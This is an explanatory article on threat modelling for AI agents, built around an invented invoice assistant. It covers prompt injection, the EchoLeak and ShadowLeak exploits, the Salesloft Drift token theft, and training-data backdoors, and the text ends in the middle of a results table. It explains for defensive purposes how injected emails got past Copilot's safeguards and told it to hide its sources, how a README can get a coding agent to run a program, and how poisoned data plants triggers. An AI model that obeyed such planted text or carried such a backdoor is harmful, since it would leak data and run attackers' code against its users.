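# Threat modelling for deployed AI systems: data poisoning, manipulated reviewers and growing authority

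## What is threat modelling, and how is it done?

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, what a system is, what an attacker could do to it, what to do about that, and whether those measures are good enough. The written result, called a threat model, describes the system's assets, its possible attackers, the ways they could do harm, and the chosen defences. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes its version as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.

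Much of the practice developed at Microsoft. In an April 1999 memo, *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team there to search its designs for six types of threat before looking for flaws in the finished code. Other fields have since adopted the practice. The US Food and Drug Administration funded MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021). In its draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, asks the people who write those standards to produce a threat model for each one.

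AI systems are a newer subject for threat modelling. Companies now connect AI models to their files, email and payment systems, with staff approving what the model proposes. An attacker can corrupt the data that such a system learns from, looks up or remembers, or get the people or programs that review its actions to approve what they should refuse. Even without an attacker, the system's authority may grow step by step beyond what anyone decided on. The vocabulary for these threats comes mostly from ordinary software security.

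### The basic terms

An asset is anything of value that an attack could damage. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a US government glossary, counts both personnel and computer systems as assets. For AI systems, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds users' trust in the system's output and the integrity of its actions.

A threat is a possible event that would harm an asset. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is the act of exploiting that weakness. Suppose a company changes a supplier's bank details whenever someone emails to ask, without checking who sent the email. The company's money is the asset, a payment into a thief's account is the threat, the missing check is the vulnerability, and a forged email is the attack.

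The thief is the attacker, which CISA defines as a party acting with malicious intent. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat more broadly, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, so a threat model can include harm that nobody intends.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or take something out. NIST's glossary entry for *attack surface* also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect on the system. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The company's mail server is a natural place for one, since anybody can send mail to it and staff act on what arrives. Trust boundaries are not physical. As MITRE and MDIC explain, they record the modellers' assumptions about how the parts interact, and two competent teams may draw them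 differently. A fair rule of thumb is to draw one wherever there is already a control such as a login, a lock or a firewall.

### The invoice assistant, an invented example

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples. By itself it can only write, so engineers connect it to other software that lets it do more. A tool is a function, such as searching a database or sending an email, that this software runs when the model's output calls for it. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over several steps, with the result of each step fed back into its input.

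Retrieval means the surrounding software searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's input. Stored memory works in much the same way, but uses notes from the system's own earlier work. Unlike training, neither changes the model. A bad note stops doing harm when someone deletes it, but the effect of bad training data can last until someone retrains or replaces the model.

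The invoice assistant is an invented system that combines these parts. It is an agent in a company's accounts office that reads suppliers' emails, looks up each supplier's record and proposes payments. A clerk approves or rejects the proposals. Sometimes the clerk corrects one, perhaps because a supplier always quotes amounts before tax, and the assistant stores the correction for next time. Once a month the company retrains the model on the clerk's decisions, so that its proposals come closer to what the clerk would accept. To save time, the company also has a rule that lets small payments to known suppliers go through without anyone's approval.

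### Four questions and what they put on paper

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who worked on the practice at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of each question.

"What are we working on?" comes first, and the answer on paper is a diagram. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because the latter invites a team to reopen everything it has ever built, most of which is expensive to change. The usual diagram is a data-flow diagram, which shows where data rests, what handles it and where it goes. The notation that MITRE and MDIC use has five symbols:

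- a sharp-cornered rectangle for an external entity, meaning a person or system outside the modellers' control
- a rounded rectangle for a process, meaning any running code
- a drum for a data store
- an arrow for a data flow
- a dashed, closed shape for a trust boundary

The shape has to be closed because a single line doesn't make clear what is inside. W3C recommends giving each element a short label and keeping a dictionary beside the diagram, so that later entries can refer to the exact part they concern. For the invoice assistant, the dictionary might begin like this:

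| Label | Element | Symbol | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Supplier | External entity | Sends invoices and messages by email |
| E2 | Clerk | External entity | Approves, rejects and corrects proposals |
| P1 | Assistant | Process | Reads email, looks up records, proposes payments |
| P2 | Small-payment rule | Process | Lets small payments to known suppliers through |
| P3 | Monthly retraining | Process | Adjusts the model to the clerk's decisions |
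| P4 | Payment system | Process | Sends the money |
| S1 | Supplier records | Data store | Holds names, bank details and history |
| S2 | Stored corrections | Data store | Holds notes for later invoices |
| S3 | Decision log | Data store | Holds what the clerk approved and rejected |

The obvious trust boundary, between the supplier and everything else, is not enough because text from a supplier can pass through the assistant into a stored correction, or into the decision log and, a month later, into the model. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, urged Microsoft's reviewers to redraw their trust boundaries for this reason. They included training data and the systems that host it in the threat model, and told reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider.

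MITRE and MDIC note that data-flow diagrams do not easily show how a system's state changes over time, and suggest adding diagrams that follow a process step by step. For example, a data-flow diagram of the invoice assistant drawn in January would still look correct in June even if the number of known suppliers had tripled.

Answering "What can go wrong?" produces a list of threats, each tied to elements of the diagram. Teams at Microsoft used to brainstorm the list. According to Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), they did much better with some structure, which came from the 1999 memo's six categories, whose initials spell STRIDE. Shostack's chart pairs each category with the property it breaks. The examples here come from the invoice assistant.

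| Category | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief sends an invoice under a real supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an account number in the supplier records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The clerk denies approving a payment, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains a copy of the suppliers' bank details |
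| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of junk invoices bring the office to a halt |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A person entitled only to send email causes a payment |

A team can try all six STRIDE categories on one element at a time, follow each data flow, or take one category and look for every place it applies. The categories overlap and, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, do not form a rigorous classification, since a successful elevation of privilege may well lead to tampering. The overlap matters little as long as the team uses STRIDE as a prompt and does not spend the meeting arguing over labels. Shostack says that the second question is worded plainly partly to prevent such arguments.

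An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top, such as "the company pays a false invoice", and shows the ways of reaching it below. Some branches are alternatives, such as altering a supplier's record or deceiving the clerk. Others require several conditions at once, as when a false invoice has to be small and also appear to come from a known supplier. Analysts sometimes attach costs or probabilities to the branches, but the tree is useful without them.

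Practitioners differ over how much to write about the attacker. W3C leaves attackers out of its example diagram, arguing that nobody can describe them all and that assumptions about their limits leave a team open to surprises. For AI systems, Microsoft wants a team to ask who the adversary is and what they want. The two approaches are compatible if the diagram describes only the system and the threat list describes what an attacker must be able to do. For the invoice assistant, it matters a good deal whether an attack requires an email address or a login to the supplier records.

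Answering "What are we going to do about it?" means choosing a response to each threat on the list. W3C sorts the possible responses into four types. The company could eliminate a threat by abolishing the small-payment rule, reduce it by telephoning any supplier whose bank details change, transfer the risk to an insurer, or accept it and write down why. W3C gives an example entry from a deliberately small model of the web. The threat is that someone on the network reads the traffic between a browser and a website, and the response is encryption, with keys agreed before any data moves. The entry also names the affected data flow and the STRIDE category, information disclosure.

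The team then adds the accepted work to its ordinary task list. Shostack treats the repairs as separate from threat modelling, because teams that count repairs as part of it come to see threat modelling as slow and heavy.

The traditional way to prioritise a long list of threats is to multiply the impact of each by its likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for AI systems at very large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It proposes setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. An accounts office handles far fewer interactions, but it has another reason to distrust the traditional method, because an attacker who discovers a one-in-a-million wording that fools the model can use it in every email.

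The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed tasks and fixed the problems. Shostack later widened it to include whether the participants would do the exercise again, and whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over the years. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* replaces "good" with "good enough", which suits beginners but doesn't define "enough".

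More fundamentally, the fourth question has no definitive answer because security is a negative requirement, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed in their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To prove that no unauthorised use can occur, one would have to show that one had anticipated every possible threat. A threat model is therefore always partial, and how often partial models catch real attacks has to be measured. W3C aims for a short, well-ordered selection of threats rather than a complete list, because developers do not absorb tables of hundreds. Teams are supposed to return to all four questions as the system changes.

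### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Since no list of threats is complete, it makes sense to limit the damage from unforeseen ones. Least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder proposed, is now widely used in the field. It requires that each part of a system hold only the permissions its current task needs. A permission is an explicit grant to perform a kind of action or reach a resource, such as the right to read a file but not change it. The principle limits the harm from an accident or break-in, and it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

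A system's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other systems, without a further decision by a person. This can be more than its permissions allow it to do directly. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara could somehow get at a certain file. One must find out whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, and whether O'Hara can change the rules about who may change that list. Similarly, the invoice assistant has permission only to propose payments, but the small-payment rule gives it the authority to make some.

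Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic way in which such authority is misused. The incident took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics for Tymshare in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

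The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the customer did not. Hardy argues that the compiler worked with permissions from both the customer and the company, and had no way to mark which source's permissions a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program like this, which an outsider can induce to use its own permissions on the outsider's behalf. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them inadequate. A ban on writing to the compiler's directory would block legitimate requests, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a file. The code was correct when written but became wrong when the staff granted the extra permission. To notice this, somebody would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

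Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The customer would supply a token for the output file, and the company would supply a separate one for the statistics file. A customer without a token for the billing file could not send output to it.

The invoice assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds the company's permissions and works on text that outsiders write. If anything, the assistant is more exposed. A file name given to the compiler was clearly a file name, but a language model receives its instructions and data in a single stream, so text from outside can take effect as a command, as Microsoft warns. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks in which someone deliberately places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In 1999, Kohnfelder and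 Garg listed something similar among the problems that software alone could not fully address. Their case was a user with an administrator's powers who opens a document from an untrusted source, whereas the invoice assistant has to open documents from outside to do its job.

### Where the three threats touch the example

Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a system that learns from, retrieves or remembers it behaves as the attacker wants. In the invoice assistant, an attacker could poison any of the three data stores: the supplier records, the stored corrections, and the decision log that feeds the monthly retraining. Two of the review questions that Marshall and colleagues put to engineers in 2019 apply directly to the retraining. How would the company know if someone had tampered with the data, and could it go back to an earlier version of the model?

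A reviewer is a person or an automated check that must approve an action, a change or a piece of data before it takes effect. The clerk is the first reviewer an attacker might manipulate. The assistant prepares the proposal that the clerk sees partly from text the supplier wrote, so an attacker can try to deceive the clerk through the assistant. Any automated check that the company adds between the assistant and the payment system would also be a reviewer and a possible target.

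Authority drift is a change in a system's authority that nobody decided on as a whole. Here it could happen through the small-payment rule, which is a standing approval, meaning a rule or saved choice that lets the system take some kind of action in future without asking. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of any scheme that saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone has to update that result when circumstances change. Each supplier added to the records as "known" widens what the assistant can pay for without a decision by the clerk, even though nobody has edited the rule. STRIDE is a poor guide to this threat. Its nearest category, elevation of privilege, means gaining capabilities without proper authorisation, but every step in the drift may have been properly authorised.

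The three threats also reinforce one another. When a false invoice deceives the clerk, the company records the approval in its decision log as an example of a correct payment and trains the next month's model on it.

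## What does connecting a model to data and tools add to the attack surface?

An attacker who manipulates a language model with no connections can do little more than make it give a bad answer, because the model can only produce text. Connecting the model to data lets other people's text into its input, and connecting it to tools lets its output have effects outside the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and argues that an agent's attack surface differs from a chatbot's in more than size. Individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm, a defence on one component can miss an attack that runs through another, and an attacker can plant something weeks before it takes effect.

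### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can usually check data that crosses a trust boundary because the expected format is known. A field for an account number can accept digits and reject everything else. If programmers omit such checks, an attacker can type database commands into a web form and get the database to run them, which is called SQL injection. A dependable remedy is to send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

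Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that a model cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted material. But Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that checking input against a fixed format, which helps against SQL injection, does not work reliably on free-form language.

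The invoice assistant reads documents full of legitimate instructions, such as "pay within 30 days" or "quote this reference". A filter that removed every instruction would also remove information the assistant needs. The filter would have to separate the instructions the sender is entitled to give from the rest, which is much harder than checking for digits.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's embarrassment. In the indirect form of prompt injection, the instruction arrives in material that the system reads while working for somebody else, and that person is usually the victim. A typical attack goes like this:

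1. An outsider writes a document containing an instruction and puts it where the system will find it, perhaps on a web page or in an email.
2. A user gives the system an ordinary task.
3. The surrounding software collects material for the task, including the outsider's document, and adds it to the model's input.
4. The model follows the outsider's instruction, and its output calls for a tool.
5. The software checks whether the user has permission for that action, finds that the user does, and runs the tool.
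6. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model finishes the original task. The user may see only a normal answer.

The fifth step repeats what happened to the compiler at Tymshare. The permission check works correctly, but it checks the wrong person's permissions. The outsider never logs in, and the log records the user's own agent doing something the user is entitled to do.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, recommend that designers assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They recommend one trust boundary where outside content enters the model's input and another where the model's output reaches a tool. At the second boundary, software should treat the output like code from an untrusted author and check it before anything runs. For the invoice assistant, this means drawing a boundary around the assistant,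 even though the company owns and runs it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak that material. The attacker didn't need access to Copilot, which only employees could use, because anybody could email an employee. Ravia (2025) gives the group's account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

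The attack begins when an employee asks Copilot a question and the software retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. The email contains an instruction to take the most sensitive item in the model's input and write it into the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appears on screen, the browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the secret to the attacker's server. Four safeguards stood in the way, and Aim Labs got past each of them:

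| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection in incoming text | The email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | It did not recognise a less common way of writing a link |
| A list of sites from which the page may load images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request |
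| Copilot's references to the sources it has used | The email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click a link or open the email, though they do have to ask Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, so it wrote one long email covering many everyday office topics, and found that this was enough to get the email retrieved.

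Two boundaries failed. The first was inside the model's input, where nothing stopped text from outside the company from affecting what the model did with the company's internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The second was the list of sites approved for outgoing requests, which included one that would relay a request to any other site. This was an ordinary web security flaw that could have existed without any AI.

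Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June, and said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it is not a case of theft.

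Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so its claim about how new the attack was calls for some caution. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case too, an email led Copilot to search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the victim had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

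Blocking the routes by which data leaves is easier than fixing the model itself. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips the troublesome links and images from incoming mail, and that it reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding those messages restores the boundary between trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, but Copilot can then no longer answer questions about them. Fortune (2025) quotes Aim's Gruss saying that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points in the chain, and that a lasting fix would need a fundamental redesign.

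Researchers found a similar weakness, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent collect inbox data and send it in a request to the attacker's web address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, this worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The request came from the agent's servers rather than the victim's computer, so the victim's employer might find no trace of it in its own monitoring.

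### The lethal trifecta

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison gave a simple rule for spotting systems open to this sort of theft. The danger arises when one system combines three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. Those fixes don't protect users who assemble their own systems. Many of these users rely on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which makes it easy to combine a tool that reads private files with one that browses the web. A single tool can be enough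 for an attack, as with GitHub's official connector, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Theft by prompt injection requires private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data out, so removing any one of the three prevents it. But a team can easily think it has removed one when it has not. For example, a tool that loads an image or displays a link provides a way out, as EchoLeak showed. If the system has a memory, the three also need not be present at the same time, because an instruction stored on Monday can take effect when the system opens a private file on Thursday.

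The invoice assistant could leak data even though it cannot send email, if it writes the reference line for each payment. A dishonest supplier could get it to copy a competitor's bank details into the reference line of a small payment, then read them on a bank statement. Under the small-payment rule, the clerk would never see the proposal. To prevent this, the company could have ordinary software check the format of the invoice number and use it to fill in the reference line.

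Even a complete removal only prevents theft of data. Other kinds of harm remain:

| Element removed | Harm that can still happen |
|---|---|
| Private data | The model runs an attacker's program or proposes paying a false invoice |
| Untrusted content | An insider misuses the system, or a thief uses stolen credentials |
| A way to send data out | The model deletes files, alters records or misleads the person who reads its answer |

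Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an example of an attack that does harm without stealing data. A user asks a coding assistant, which can browse the web and run commands, to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to a project's introductory file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. If the assistant does so, the attacker's program is running on the user's machine before anyone has looked for private data. Of the STRIDE categories, the trifecta covers information disclosure but leaves most of tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege to other defences. A team that tests only for the trifecta will miss the false invoice, which is probably the threat an accounts office cares about most.

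Companies also sell filters that look for injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of claims that they catch 95% of attacks, because that would be a failing grade in web security. The attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying until an attack gets through. The trifecta is useful because it does not depend on how well current models and filters resist these attacks, which has to be measured.

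### Describing the attacker

Whether an attack is realistic depends on who could carry it out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attackers by position, with separate classes for outsiders, people who control content that the agent reads, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and connected services that someone has taken over. For the invoice assistant, it is worth separating strangers from known suppliers, and the clerk from other insiders:

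| Position | Example | What the position allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A stranger who emails the accounts office | Putting text into the assistant's input |
| Known supplier | A business in the supplier records, or a thief using its mailbox | The same, and receiving small payments that nobody reviews |
| User | The clerk | Approving payments, and writing corrections that the assistant stores |
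| Insider | An engineer who maintains the system | Changing the records, the rule or the assistant's instructions |
| Component maker | The developer of a plug-in | Supplying a component with hidden behaviour |
| Connected service | The company that hosts the email | Returning false data, or misusing the access it holds |

For the invoice assistant, "suppliers" means the businesses that sell the company paper and printer ink. Security writers often use the word differently, to mean whoever provides a system's components.

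An attacker's position is weak evidence of how much they know about the system. Aim Labs attacked Copilot without knowing how it retrieved documents, and made up for this by covering many topics. A known supplier might discover the limit for small payments by sending invoices of different sizes and noting which ones the company pays at once. Relying on an attacker's ignorance is therefore risky if they can learn what they need from the system's ordinary behaviour.

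Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list seven attacker goals, and separate those that give the attacker more leverage from those that do the final damage. The first group includes gaining extra permissions, establishing a lasting foothold and tampering with a component. The second includes data theft, fraud and running up the victim's computing bill. Making the system produce wrong output or break its rules can belong to either group. The distinction helps with ranking threats, because an attack that only plants a false note in the assistant's memory looks harmless if one ignores what the note makes possible later.

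Persistence is how long the attacker's influence lasts. An injected instruction normally affects one session. A poisoned document works as long as it stays in the searchable collection, a false memory until someone deletes it, and a stolen credential until someone revokes it.

A team can test its defences against a short profile of the attacker. Reddy and Gujral write one for EchoLeak, in which the attacker wants internal information, can email an employee, cannot query Copilot, and has no inside help. The profile shows that tighter control over who can log in to Copilot would not have helped.

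### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A theft in August 2025 came through a connected service instead. Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, provides an AI chat agent for business websites. TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks* explains that an integration copies conversations and sales leads into Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. To do this, Drift holds access tokens for its customers' accounts. These credentials let one program into another without a password.

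According to the law firm MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the thefts for Google and its security firm Mandiant. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, they report that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys that would let them break into other services, such as Amazon's cloud. They deleted records of their queries, but the logs survived.

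On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. On 28 August the investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators now told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The Hacker News (2025) reported Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

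The failure was at the boundary between Salesloft and its customers. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine, and Salesforce accepted them as it should. A token of this kind identifies the program it belongs to, not the person using it, so the thieves could access whatever Drift could.

The theft would probably have gone the same way if Drift had been a chat tool with no AI in it, because nobody had to deceive a model. It still belongs in a threat model for AI systems because companies connect AI products to their data by granting this kind of access. An intruder who breaks into one vendor can reach hundreds of its customers. Checking for the lethal trifecta would not have given any warning either. Removing untrusted content protects against injected orders, but a thief with a valid token can give orders directly. A Drift customer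 drawing a data-flow diagram would have done better to look at the arrow from Drift into the customer's own records and ask what somebody else could do with the same access, and how quickly anyone could withdraw it.

### Cheaper attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software built for security testing, which searches a target for weaknesses and tries to exploit them with little human direction. The agency explained that these tools are cheap to run with "capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models (quoted in CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

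This can take little skill. In the same article, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the AI tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools made attacks faster, more thorough and more persistent, but also noisier and so easier to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It thought that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

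This leaves a threat model's list of positions and goals much the same but changes how many people can act from each position. A small firm can no longer assume that skilled attackers will spend their time elsewhere. The warning concerned weaknesses in ordinary software, so it is not evidence that prompt injection has become more common. It is more relevant to cases like Drift, because the NCSC said that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The same tools could probably also try thousands of wordings against a model, at least where the attacker can see which ones work.

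The NCSC issued a stronger warning on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this a significant step up and urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

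## How can an attacker poison what a model learns in training?

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, unlike an injected instruction or a false note in a system's memory. The change affects every company that uses the model, including those that never saw the data.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and uses tools. Fine-tuning means further training of this kind. A company also fine-tunes a finished model when it adapts the model to its own work, as the invoice assistant's owners do every month.

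### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker wrote or altered, usually counted in tokens. Some poisoning makes a model worse all the time. Banerjee, writing for the policy institute IAPS, gives the example of a model with a systematic political bias. This kind of damage appears in ordinary use, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it.

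A backdoor stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The payload is what the model then does, such as leaking a file or running a command. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the payload appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A virus scanner has no malicious code to recognise, because the backdoor consists of learned numbers.

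Researchers measure how well a backdoor hides by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on tasks that contain no trigger. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, does this with two sets of programming tasks. If the scores match, a customer who tests the model before buying it will see nothing wrong.

A threat model should consider who supplies the trigger, because this affects how much access the attacker needs. An attacker who chooses a string of odd characters must find a way to get that string into the deployed model's input, as well as poisoning the training data. This second step is unnecessary if the trigger is something that turns up in the victim's own work.

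### Points of entry

Anyone can publish a page on the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The estimate describes what an attacker could do, not a known attack.

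Developers also download datasets that other people assembled, or pay contractors to write examples. An attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust, as ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes. An attacker could also infiltrate a contractor, although Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this is.

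Attackers can also poison the recordings of agents at work that developers often use to train other agents. Suppose a developer records an agent browsing live websites. If one of those websites contains an injected instruction and the agent obeys it, the recording becomes a training example of obeying injected instructions. *Malice in Agentland*, the research behind ServiceNow's account, calls this environment poisoning. It also covers poisoned fine-tuning data and base models that already contain a backdoor. It found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%.

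An attacker can also poison the human feedback used in training. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers during training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who attacked this stage by poisoning the human preference data.

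The invoice assistant's decision log is a simple kind of human feedback. A dishonest supplier cannot write to the log, but can choose what goes into the invoices. Suppose the supplier sends many honest invoices that contain the same unusual phrase and are large enough to need the clerk's approval. The clerk correctly approves every one, and after a few months of retraining the model may have learned to associate the phrase with approval. The supplier can then use the phrase on a false invoice. No record in the log is wrong, so checking the clerk's past decisions for mistakes would not find the attack.

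Finally, an attacker can tamper with a finished model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download a copy, alter it and upload it again. The security company AISLE planted the same backdoor in five such models, with one small round of fine-tuning for each. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports the same outcome in every model the company validated.

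Some poisoning attempts fail. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The experimenters poisoned the benchmark so that it accepted code with a backdoor but did not require it. In one such agent, neither of the two models tested developed tools that added the backdoor by default. A different benchmark, which involved reading data files, led agents to adopt an unsafe way of loading files when a safe one would have worked. The agents seem to have picked up this unsafe habit more easily than the deliberate backdoor.

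### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data looked at what chatbots write. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoned web text could make a fully trained agent issue a harmful command. They assumed an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data and knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training.

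The team built three models from scratch on the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, was poison.

Post-training used only clean data and had three steps. The models learned first from example conversations and terminal commands, then from pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 command-line tasks that software could check. This produced agents that turn a user's request into a terminal command.

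The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they can change what the attack does even though the payload is fixed. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a run of characters that ordinary text does not contain, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path that includes a certain company's name, which a user at that company might well type.

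The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, measured after all post-training. Under "any of 32", a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the payload. The single-try figures, from the paper's appendix, are the share of all tries that produced it.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single try |
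|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

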